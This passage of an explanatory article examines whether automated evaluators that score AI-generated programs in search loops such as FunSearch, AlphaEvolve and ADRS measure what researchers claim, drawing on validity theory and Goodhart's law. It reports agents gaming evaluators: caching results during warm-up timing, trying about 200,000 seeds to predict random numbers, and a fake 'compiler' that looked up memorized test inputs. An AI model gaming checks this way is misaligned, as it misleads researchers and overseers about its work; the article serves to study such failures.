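# Validity of automated evaluators that score AI-generated candidates

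## How automated evaluators steer a search by AI

An automated evaluator is software that runs something an AI system has made, checks it and returns a score. Since about 2023, researchers have built search systems around these evaluators. In such a system, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants, writes a program. The evaluator scores it, and the system then shows the model some of the better earlier programs and asks for another. The search may run for a hundred rounds or a million, after which the researcher takes the program with the highest score. These searches have found new mathematical constructions, scheduling rules now used in data centers, and faster code for GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run.

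A candidate is anything the AI system proposes, such as a program or design, and the generator is the model or agent that proposes it. The evaluator is the code that runs, checks and scores candidates, plus any AI model that acts as a judge. It works within an evaluation environment, which consists of the workloads (the inputs, traces or configurations on which candidates run), the simulator or real system, the permissions, the feedback sent to the generator, and the records.

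### Once round the loop

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the loop into five components in *Let the Barbarians In*. They work on computer systems such as networks, databases and cloud schedulers, and call their approach AI-driven research for systems (ADRS). One of their tasks, "Can't Be Late" (CBL), illustrates these components. Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price but may take them back at any moment. A candidate is a policy that must finish every job by its deadline. While a job runs, the policy decides whether to use a spot instance, pay full price for an on-demand machine, or wait.

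The researcher supplies a problem statement, a simple working program and an evaluator. Here the program is a greedy policy that uses spot instances until the deadline comes into danger, and the evaluator is a simulator that replays recorded histories ("traces") of spot availability. A round then goes like this:

1. The prompt generator assembles a text for the LLM from the problem statement, background such as the simulator's code, and some earlier candidates.
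2. The solution generator sends that prompt to one or more LLMs, which return a new policy, usually as an edit to an existing one.
3. The evaluator checks that the code parses and fits the simulator's interface, runs the policy on a sample of the traces, and reports the average saving over Uniform Progress, the best published policy, with a breakdown by configuration.
4. Storage keeps the policy, its output, its score and the feedback.
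5. The solution selector picks some of the stored policies, and these go into the next prompt.

The loop stops when a good enough candidate appears, the budget runs out or the researcher ends it. A person can watch and add advice to later prompts, though *EvoMaestro* (2026), a paper on making such searches easier to direct by hand, describes the loop in existing systems as fully automatic. Much of the vocabulary comes from biology. A stored program used as the starting point for a new one is its parent, an edit to one parent is a mutation, and a program that combines several parents is a crossover.

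Most ADRS searches use a simulator instead of the real system, because a real system's code is often too long for an LLM to read at once and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster.

### Why the score does two jobs

In the "Can't Be Late" search, early candidates tracked recent spot availability. Later ones added a lock that held the job on full-price machines as the deadline approached. Others replaced a fragile estimate of how long a spot instance would last with one that ignored outliers, and the final policy added a response to trends. The score measured how much money a policy saved. Because each step built on programs that had scored well, the score also determined which ideas the LLM saw next.

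Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give an explicit rule for this second job, one of several that their search framework offers. Rank the stored programs by score, with rank $r_i = 1$ for the best, and choose program $i$ as the parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every program is equally likely to become the parent, and as $\alpha$ grows, the choice narrows to the current best. With ten stored programs and $\alpha = 1$, the top program becomes the parent about 34% of the time and the bottom one about 3.4%. An evaluator fault that lifts a worthless program from last place to first therefore makes it ten times as likely to be chosen. If the program earned its score by exploiting a loophole in the evaluator, its descendants can inherit the exploit and score well too. A random error in one timing measurement does less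 lasting harm because the evaluator measures each child anew, but it can still lead the search to build on a poor program.

*Weight Coding* (2026), in which LLM agents edit the numerical weights of a large recommender system, gives a small example of such a fault. The score was recall@10, which measures how often the item a user really chose appears among the top ten recommendations. The evaluator ranked that item by counting only the items with strictly higher scores, so every tie went in its favor. A diagnostic edit that made items harder to tell apart, by collapsing their internal representations, raised recall from 0.626 to 0.639. If the search had found that edit under the original rule, the edit would have looked like progress and a good starting point for the next one. The researchers then also computed the score with ties counted against the chosen item.

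Scores also influence later candidates in ways other than parent selection. OpenEvolve, another search framework, sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores strictly higher, so a program with an inflated score can block programs with accurate scores. ShinkaEvolve uses scores to decide which of several LLMs to call more often. It also periodically has a model summarize what the successful programs did and adds the advice to later prompts. *From Search to Signal* (2026) trains the generator during the search on rewards that depend on the evaluator's results. Deleting a bad candidate from storage would not undo its influence on a model that has already trained on it.

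An evaluator inside a search loop differs from a benchmark, a fixed test that researchers run on a finished model, mainly because it affects what the system produces next. Errors in a benchmark make the published score wrong but don't change the model. When an evaluator mistakenly scores some candidates too high, the search will tend to favor them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) therefore counts the evaluator as part of the research system and calls it "the component most exposed to gaming", because the system directly optimizes the score rather than the quality it represents.

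A single run can use some metrics to steer the search and keep others out of it. In *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite research code, the system uses one metric whenever it decides whether to accept a change. It checks a second metric every ten rounds and may undo recent changes based on the result, which happened 2.7 times per run on average. It computes a third once per run, and no part of the loop reads it, so this metric works much like a benchmark.

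### From FunSearch to research agents

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these searches with FunSearch, which pairs an LLM with an evaluator. They applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. The LLM wrote only a short priority function. A fixed program added points in order of priority and skipped any that would break the rule, so a function had few ways to score well without producing a large valid set. Each prompt included two earlier functions, and the search drew about a million samples from the LLM, typically with 15 processes writing functions and 150 scoring them. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

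AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves whole files, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed evaluations of 20 minutes or less, while AlphaEvolve handles hundreds of lines in any language and allows evaluations that last hours. AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of samples rather than millions. In the paper's own mathematical work, the candidates were often search programs. The evaluator gave each program a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. At launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also described results from Google's own infrastructure, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and a 23% speed-up of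 a core operation that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

AlphaEvolve was closed software, but open frameworks soon followed or adapted its design. OpenEvolve reimplements its main ideas. GEPA has an LLM describe in words what went wrong, and keeps candidates that do best on particular test instances, even if their average scores are lower. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is designed to waste fewer samples, for instance by rejecting programs too similar to ones it already has. It beat AlphaEvolve's result on a circle-packing problem using 150 samples. The frameworks also differ in whether an incorrect program can serve as a parent for new ones. *EvoRank* (2026) uses a later framework, SkyDiscover, to evolve the code that ranks search results. In *EvoRank*, markers in the source file show which regions the LLM may edit, and the rest stays fixed.

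Other systems give the loop to an agent, an LLM that can run commands and decide its own next step. Fortune (2026) reported in March on "autoresearch", a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over two days, an agent ran 700 experiments on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. *ConflictGuide* (2026) explains that the agent in the public version edits the training program, starts the training, reads the result and decides whether to keep the change. In *ConflictGuide*'s own experiments, the agent only proposed edits, and a protected program did the rest. This difference matters for the evaluator because an agent that runs the whole loop also handles the evidence about its own work.

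By late 2026, such loops do routine engineering as well as research. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its AI chips. The system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a job that had taken people months. Outside users have had access since December 2025, when Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on Google Cloud. The payments company Klarna has used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Research agents have also become more independent. In *Athanor* (2026), an agent twelve hours into a run compared a model's answers before and after 25 training steps and traced a fault to the way the training code sampled text. It then wrote a replacement for that code and continued training with it.

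### Five systems tasks and their results

Much of the detailed evidence about evaluators comes from a handful of ADRS tasks. "Can't Be Late" is one, and four others recur.

Expert parallelism load balancing (EPLB) applies to mixture-of-experts models, which are LLMs built from many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process any given piece of text. A candidate sets how many copies of each expert to keep and which GPU holds each copy. Its score combines how evenly the load is spread with how fast the rearrangement is.

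Cloudcast is the problem of finding the cheapest way to send data from one cloud region to several others when providers charge for outgoing traffic. A candidate specifies the paths, and the evaluator adds up the charges over ten configurations.

Prism distributes several LLMs across a shared pool of GPUs to lower the highest pressure on any one GPU. A GPU's pressure is its rate of incoming requests, weighted by their service targets, divided by the memory left for the models' working cache.

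Transaction scheduling (TXN) is the task of ordering database transactions so that those using the same data delay each other as little as possible. The measure is makespan, the total time to finish all the transactions. The task has an online version, which strictly limits the information available to the scheduler, and an offline version, which schedules whole batches.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) coined the term ADRS and reported a fivefold speed-up on EPLB. *Let the Barbarians In*, published two months later, covers ten tasks with three frameworks and two LLMs, and its overview lists a gain on nine of the tasks. The table shows its figures for the five tasks above, with both numbers where the overview and the detailed case study differ.

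| Task | Compared with | Best result | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPLB | Unpublished code from a leading AI lab, 19.5 ms | 1.51 ms, 13 times as fast, with similar balance | 5 hours, up to $15 |
| Cloudcast | Published human design | No improvement | 1 hour, up to $15 |
| Prism | Published human design | 20.9% lower cost, or an 18.5% higher score | 1 hour, up to $15 |
| TXN | Best published rule online; greedy rule offline | Equal online; 60% or 34% better offline | Under 2 hours, up to $20 |
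| CBL | Uniform Progress | Savings 6% or 7% higher on average; at most 35% or 16% | 5 hours, up to $30 |

The two offline figures for transaction scheduling may be nearly the same gain in different units, since finishing a batch in 34% less time means about 52% more throughput. The spread for "Can't Be Late" is harder to explain, and the averages are safer to use.

Every run in the table lasted 100 iterations, a budget that is common in this literature more by convention than because it is optimal. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies with many combinations of starting runs and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. Framework comparisons based on a few runs, such as the three per setting in the ADRS work, therefore deserve some caution.

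The prices leave out human labor, most of which goes into the problem statement and the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues estimate this work at a few hours to a few days per task, and Georgiev and colleagues at no more than a few hours for a typical mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the search rewarded before it led to valid solutions. The estimates probably differ because a mathematician can often write down exactly what counts as a solution, while an expert with a messier problem may learn what the evaluator lacks only from candidates that exploit the gaps.

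### Where an evaluation environment can fail

The workloads can cover too few situations, so a policy tuned to one pattern of spot availability does badly on others. A simulator can also leave out something that matters in the real system. For example, the one for transaction scheduling treats every operation as taking one unit of time.

Problems can also arise from the action space, meaning what the generator may change and what a candidate may do while it runs. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), a search for faster algorithms in molecular simulation, lets its agent edit only one file and forbids it to change the evaluator, the test molecules or the criteria for success. Even without tampering, a search can exploit gaps in metrics and correctness checks. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks that tested a condition such as positivity only at discrete points, when it had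 to hold everywhere.

Noise can make a lucky candidate look like a good one, as in a network simulation whose data flows start at random times. Feedback can have too little detail to guide the generator, or so much that candidates overfit the test data. Provenance, the record of where a candidate and its score came from, matters because a high score does not establish a discovery. OpenEvolve arrived at the best published rule for online transaction scheduling from a random start, but Cheng and colleagues think the rule was probably in the LLM's training data. A check that detects a bad candidate may not be able to reject it, in which case the candidate stays in storage with its score and can become a parent in the next round.

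## What it means for an evaluator to be valid

An evaluator is valid if its score is good evidence for the claim that people base on it, under the conditions in which they use it. Suppose a policy for "Can't Be Late" beats Uniform Progress in the simulator. The score directly supports the claim that the policy saves more money on the recorded traces. The claim that it will save more next year also depends on whether next year's spot availability resembles the recordings, and the claim that it will save money in a real cloud also depends on how accurately the simulator models one. The size of the saving is almost no evidence of whether an AI system has invented a new scheduling idea.

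### From psychological tests to language models

Psychologists developed much of this vocabulary for tests of people. A personality test may be meant to measure an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct and proposed checking whether a test measures it by predicting what else should be true if it does. In their example, scores on an anxiety test should rise with sweating under threat of failure and with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and should have little to do with social class. Each confirmed prediction supports the claim that the test measures the construct, while a failed one means that something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment.

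In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Cronbach and Meehl argued that one validates "a principle for making inferences" rather than a test, because a test can support some inferences and not others. They also warned against treating the outside measure used to check a test as beyond question. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sense of hot and cold, but thermometers proved more accurate than that sense. Similarly, an engineer whose evaluator gives scores that differ from expert opinion can't assume that the evaluator is wrong.

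*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Michael Kane's later version of this idea to machine learning benchmarks. In this approach, one states exactly what one wants to infer from the score before collecting evidence for the inference. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) notes that Kane also held that bolder claims need more evidence.

Benchmark builders often skip the work of showing that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. The experts examined the phenomenon each benchmark was supposed to measure, the task, the metric and the final claim. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence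 of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The standard for evidence was also lenient, since an author's argument that the design captured what users want could count.

A benchmark's name can also misdescribe what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. A researcher can test an evaluator of programs the same way, by checking whether its ranking agrees with a different measure of the same quality, and whether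 it agrees just as well with something irrelevant, such as program length.

### Reliability, correct code and usefulness for search

A reliable evaluator returns nearly the same score when it measures the same candidate again. In a case described in *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored treatment plans for nineteen short rheumatology patient cases, once for conformity to policy and once for fit with the evidence. Agreement over two runs was 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Researchers had established that the judge was reliable, but not that its scores tracked the quality of care. There was some reason for doubt, because the judge scored experts' plans above AI plans on policy but level with or below them on evidence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the general point that a reliable benchmark is only a means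 to a reliable estimate of the capability behind it.

Steps that make a score more repeatable can make it less valid. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorting task that generated its data from a fixed seed and copied the same array into each of five timed trials. Identical inputs make timings easier to compare, but they also let a program store its answer in the first trial and return it in the other four.

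An evaluator can be invalid even when its code has no bugs. A common way to check GPU code is to run it and a trusted version on random inputs and compare the outputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that testing a ReLU program on random negative numbers is uninformative, because ReLU returns zero for every negative input. A program that always returns zero would pass, even though the comparison code worked as written.

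A score can also be useful for guiding a search without being the quantity that anyone wants to report. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, with illegal arrangements ranked below all others. They had more success, and sooner, with a continuous score based on distances, which could reward an arrangement for coming closer to contact. The final claim still concerned contact, so a near miss with an excellent distance score could help generate better candidates but would not count as a result.

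### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues split validity in two for benchmarks of AI agents. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. It has outcome validity if the evaluator returns a positive result if and only if the agent has solved the task. The full chain is

$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive result}$$

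and each link can break in either direction. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any ticketing rules. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of task validity. Outcome validity fails on KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU code, where incomplete tests inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

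For a search over programs, the first link often matters less. A company that wants a cheaper scheduling policy doesn't need the language model to have any particular skill, as long as the policy works. But the first link matters again when someone makes a claim about the generator. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent was supposed to search for a short sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any 16 numbers. The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons and received full marks. The score was sound evidence that the network sorts, but very weak evidence that the agent can search for one.

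### Protocol validity and the Mislead gap

In the sorting-network case, the answer and the check were both correct, so the fault lay in what the agent could use. Shao and colleagues therefore assess the validity of the whole protocol, which they divide into the environment, the flow of information to the agent, the scoring function and the verification mechanism. Scoring assigns credit, and verification provides evidence that the agent earned it in the way the claim assumes. They define a protocol as valid if a high score still requires the intended capability.

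In their account, failure has three steps. The protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads people about the capability. They measure the inflation by what they call the Mislead gap,

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. In one of their probes, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which. The data generator happened to list every cause before its effects. The agent's code assumed this order and considered only earlier variables as possible causes, which raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. The gap is 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621, so about 97% of the final score came from the ordering. Shuffling the variables removes the shortcut.

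The measured gaps in five cases ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, but some are less certain than others. The smallest comes from science questions, where answers that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, but runs that found the paper may have differed from the rest in other ways. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels any error that affects both equally, so $G$ doesn't change if an evaluator adds 0.1 to every score.

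An evaluation can be invalid even when the agent exploits nothing. One agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the summary it had been asked for, but the evaluator gave the empty submission a perfect score, so the gap between the score and the true quality was 1.00. In another task, which asked for a fast way to join two tables, the agent could read the folder that held the expected answers. It ignored them and wrote a genuine program, so its score was not misleading. The protocol still failed the definition of validity, because an agent could have scored well without being able to write a join. It helps to judge the protocol separately from the score, because one agent's failure to exploit a flaw is little evidence that the next agent won't.

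### Why winners tend to carry favorable errors

The central worry about evaluators inside a search rests on a short argument:

1. A candidate's score is the target quantity plus an error, $S = T + E$.
2. Candidates differ in their errors.
3. The search keeps candidates with high scores.
4. So the candidates it keeps tend to have errors in their favor.

The first premise is true by definition once the target quantity $T$ exists on the same scale as the score, because the error is then the difference between them. The difficulty is defining $T$. "Seconds saved on next month's traffic" has a definite value even if nobody knows it yet, but "better code" has no definite value until someone defines the term.

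An evaluator with inaccurate scores can still rank candidates correctly if the error is the same for each. Suppose two policies save 20% and 15%, but the evaluator omits a fee that costs each of them 5 points, so they score 25% and 20%. The better policy still wins, and the 5-point difference between them is correct, but a reported saving of 25% would be wrong. Now suppose the fee applies only to policies that move jobs between machines, and only the second policy moves them, at a cost of 8 points. It scores 23% and beats the policy that saves 20%, though its true saving is 15%. An equal error is also hard to rely on for long. If every early policy moves jobs about equally often, the missing fee looks harmless until the search finds a policy that moves them constantly.

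How much the third premise matters depends on the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens as selection becomes stricter. Let $T$ and $E$ follow normal distributions around zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If the target varies more than the error, then for a high threshold $s$

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S > s] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, s$$

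With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and no covariance, the fraction is 0.8. Selection still finds better candidates, but about a fifth of their apparent advantage is error. As the threshold rises, the correlation between score and target among the winners shrinks toward zero, so the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top few candidates is best.

The covariance can overturn the argument's conclusion. If $c = -1.5$, meaning the evaluator tends to underrate good candidates, the fraction is 1.25 and the winners are on average better than their scores. If the two variances are swapped, so that the error varies more than the target, the same covariance gives a fraction of −0.25, and higher scores go with worse candidates.

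Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous cause more trouble. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing the score does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how likely extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which the candidates with the lowest true value have the largest errors. As the score threshold for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls to zero.

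Speed scores can easily behave like this. An honest improvement might make a program twice as fast, while a program that skips the work may appear hundreds of times faster and be worthless. The theorems describe a limit in which scores grow without bound, so they apply less directly to a score capped at 1.0. They also assume that candidates are drawn from a fixed distribution, but a search that builds on earlier winners keeps changing that distribution. Selection also favors candidates whose scores are inflated by random measurement error, though repeated measurement reduces this error.

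### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These results belong to the literature on Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The selection argument above is the regressional variant, which the paper describes as unavoidable for any inexact metric, though in its simple model selection still improves the goal.

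In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the relation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates a version of the causal variant with answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. If so, selecting for length makes answers longer but not better.

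The adversarial variant involves an agent whose goal differs from that of the person who chose the metric. The agent need not be hostile, since an instruction to maximize the score already creates this difference. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* did not expect to see this variant because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might break down with stronger models. In 2026, Shao and colleagues reported a clear case. A test of choice under uncertainty generated its random numbers from a seed, and an agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round exactly, which let it compute the best choice in every later round. The agent scored 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy.

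### An evaluator that works on human designs

If an evaluator ranks twenty human designs in exactly the order of their performance in production, that is good evidence that it is valid for similar designs. It is much weaker evidence that the evaluator is valid for the winner of a long search, because the search may have reached extreme designs unlike those twenty.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The evaluator may leave out an effect that is small among ordinary designs and large among extreme ones, like the missing fee for moving jobs. Or the relation may change abruptly, as when the wind exceeds the range of a gauge and the readings come out too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than the regressional effect. One can estimate the spread of ordinary error and discount the winner's score, but data from ordinary designs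 may give no sign of what happens among extreme ones.

Another probe from Shao and colleagues shows that an evaluator's validity can change abruptly from one program to the next. The task was load balancing for mixture-of-experts models, the same kind of problem as EPLB. The evaluator ran each program three times to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. This is a sensible way to compare the speeds of programs that do the computation every time. But one agent's program saved its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the measurement, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. The code did not look suspicious, because caching is ordinary programming practice. Checking that the evaluator correctly ranked programs without a cache would not have revealed the problem, however many were checked.

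According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test holds up as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their performance at school, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. A search resembles very intensive coaching, so the equivalent check is to measure the target quantity on the optimized candidates themselves and see whether it rose along with the score.

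### A proof checker that makes no mistakes

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. If it never accepts an invalid proof, it is a valid evaluator for the claim that a formal statement has a proof, however heavily a search has optimized candidates to pass it. But a mathematician usually wants to claim that the theorem they had in mind is true. That also requires the formal statement to express the theorem correctly, which the checker does not test.

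Georgiev and colleagues used three Google systems to search for Kakeya sets that are as small as possible. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found constructions, Deep Think derived formulas for their size with proofs, and in one instance AlphaProof turned the argument into a Lean proof. For a three-dimensional grid with 101 points along each side, one of the formulas gives 266,501 points. If someone had mistakenly written "some direction" instead of "every direction" in the definition, a single line of 101 points would qualify, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it does.

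A result that small would reveal the mistake. Other mistakes are harder to notice. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, no object satisfies them, so any conclusion about such objects has a valid proof. Georgiev and colleagues checked the formulas outside the formal system by comparing them with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. In four dimensions they had no exact formula to compare, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked the proof by hand.

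The selection argument applies differently depending on who writes the formal statement. If people set the statement before the search, a mistake in it affects every candidate proof equally, so the search can't favor one proof over another because of it. But with such a mistake, an accepted proof still doesn't establish the intended theorem. If the generator writes both the statement and the proof, mistakes in the statement vary between candidates. Statements that have drifted toward something trivial are easier to prove, so a search that rewards accepted proofs will tend to find them.

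### How an unchanged evaluator can lose its validity

An evaluator can stop being valid even if its code stays the same, because the candidates can change. The timing program in the load-balancing probe was adequate until a candidate with a cache arrived. The generator can change as well. Shao and colleagues write that protocol validity depends on the agents under test and the time of the test, because better search and planning let an agent find shortcuts that earlier ones missed. And once someone publishes a good solution, a task that used to require search may require only a lookup.

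The claim is perhaps the easiest part to change without anyone noticing. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* warns that a result may lose its original limits as it passes into papers, platforms and public discussion. A report that a policy saved 7% more than Uniform Progress in a simulation on recorded traces can turn into a statement that AI cuts cloud bills by 7%, even though the simulator did not measure actual bills.

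## Representative workloads and held-out tests

The 7% advantage over Uniform Progress comes from tests on recorded traces. Like any workload, these traces can be representative only of a stated use, such as "jobs of one to three days in these four regions over the next year".

Some notation makes this exact. Describe the use as a probability distribution $P$ over cases, and let $Y(c, x)$ be how well candidate $c$ does on case $x$. The target quantity $T$ and the score $S$ are then

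$$T(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[Y(c, x)], \qquad S(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(c, x_i)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the cases that the evaluator runs. The workload is representative if $S(c)$ is close to $T(c)$ for every candidate that the search might keep.

### Frequency, rare cases and specialization

Workload designers usually begin by matching the frequency of real cases. TPC-H and TPC-DS are standard tests for analytical databases, but Krid, Stoian and Kipf (2025) report in *Redbench* that both lack the patterns of real workloads, particularly shifts in distribution. A later paper from the same project, also called *Redbench* (2025), adds that both benchmarks lack repeated queries and queries that work mostly on text. Matching real use is hard for outside researchers because the traces they can get don't contain the original queries or databases. *PBench* (2025) therefore selects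 and combines queries from existing benchmarks until their combined statistics roughly match those of the real workload. For processor design, *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) collects a large pool of programs and uses statistics to pick a small subset that represents the pool, though the subset can't represent real use better than the pool does.

A workload sampled at real frequencies can miss rare cases that matter. Suppose every spot machine in a region disappears on one day in 200, and a careless policy then misses its deadlines. A random sample of 50 days has a 78% chance of containing no such day. The researcher can add a few of these days, but then the average gives them too much weight. The evaluator should either weight them by their real frequency or use them as a separate validity check. A separate check suits "Can't Be Late", where a policy is valid only if it meets every deadline.

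A workload can get both of these right and still let the generator specialize to it. Suppose a service receives inputs of 1,000 different sizes, all equally common, and the evaluator times every candidate on the same ten sizes, drawn at random. For any program written before the draw, the average speed-up over the ten is an unbiased estimate of the average speed-up in use. But a search run against those ten sizes could find a program that checks for them and runs ten times as fast on them, while running 10% slower on the other 990. Its score would be 10, although its average speed-up in use would be 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.99, slightly worse than no change. The mixtures in *PBench* would have the same weakness if someone ran a search against them, because a candidate could recognize the published queries.

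### Overfitting to the search workloads

A candidate has overfitted when its gain depends on features of the search workloads that the intended use doesn't share. Cheng and colleagues report this for the "Can't Be Late" task, where limiting the search to one pattern of spot availability led to worse results on unseen workloads, and including diverse traces reduced the problem. They give no figures for this comparison, and the appendix they cite describes a different experiment. That experiment set aside 70% of the data for testing and compared a search on 3% of the remaining traces with a search on all of them. The savings curves had similar shapes, and the greedy policy, Uniform Progress and the evolved policy ranked in the same order. Both findings could be right, since a small sample may still include several availability patterns. The headline savings for this task come from the full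 evaluation set, which appears to include the 30% of traces that supplied feedback during the search, so the saving on unseen traces alone may be a little lower.

Better evidence comes from processor design. *MOSAIC* (2026) used one program as the search workload and four others as the test. On the test programs, the hit rate (the share of requests that find their data in fast memory) fell by 9 to 14 percentage points for designs from AlphaEvolve and another earlier method, and by 1.6 to 4.1 for the paper's own method. A raw drop is hard to interpret because some programs are harder to serve from fast memory than others. Comparing methods is more informative because they all faced the same programs, but FunSearch's drop was small only because its hit rate on the search workload was just 22.0%. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that two of the four search frameworks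 overfitted on at least 30% of their contest-style optimization problems, and it recommends reporting a private-test score next to every public one.

Overfitting can change which candidate scores highest. *Agentic Architect* (2026) evolved rules for deciding what a processor's cache should discard, using 58 traces in the search, then tested the designs on 155 others. On the search traces, the top evolved design sped up the processor by a factor of 1.060, a strong human design by 1.059, and a second evolved design by 1.049. On the new traces, the second evolved design led with 1.040, and the other two fell to 1.024 and 1.017. Keeping only the top scorer from the search would have discarded the better design. The rankings for another component, the prefetcher, stayed mostly the same on new traces.

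Some gains carry over to held-out tests. *AVO* (2026) evolved GPU code for attention, the central operation in most LLMs, using four sequence lengths with two masking options each. The researchers then timed the results on 80 configurations. The two evolved programs beat NVIDIA's library on 68 and 75 of them, and the specialist FlashAttention-4 code on 74 and 68, with average gains between 2.5% and 10%. This is good evidence that the programs were not narrowly tuned to the configurations used in the search. However, every batch size and sequence length in the larger test was a power of two, so it could not detect code that is fast only at powers of two.

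Held-out tests can cover the same requirements as visible tests. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined the same features. Agents nearly always got top marks on the visible tests, but a gap between the visible and held-out pass rates persisted, and longer searches did not reliably shrink it. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which seems too strong as a general label, because an agent that honestly wrote every feature but failed to connect them would show the same gap. One agent did plainly cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs.

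### An experiment with one held-out configuration per task

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) is the most detailed study of specialization by a search. It uses 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs (kernels). Ten tasks, the Metal-Sci suite, come from scientific computing. The other twelve, Metal-ZK, come from cryptography, mostly from zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

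Each run began with a working kernel, the seed, and one of three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model saw the best kernel so far with detailed results and proposed a new one, and the loop kept whichever scored higher. The evaluator ran every kernel on three configurations, such as three input sizes. If $f_i$ is the kernel's speed on configuration $i$ as a fraction of the hardware's limit, the score was

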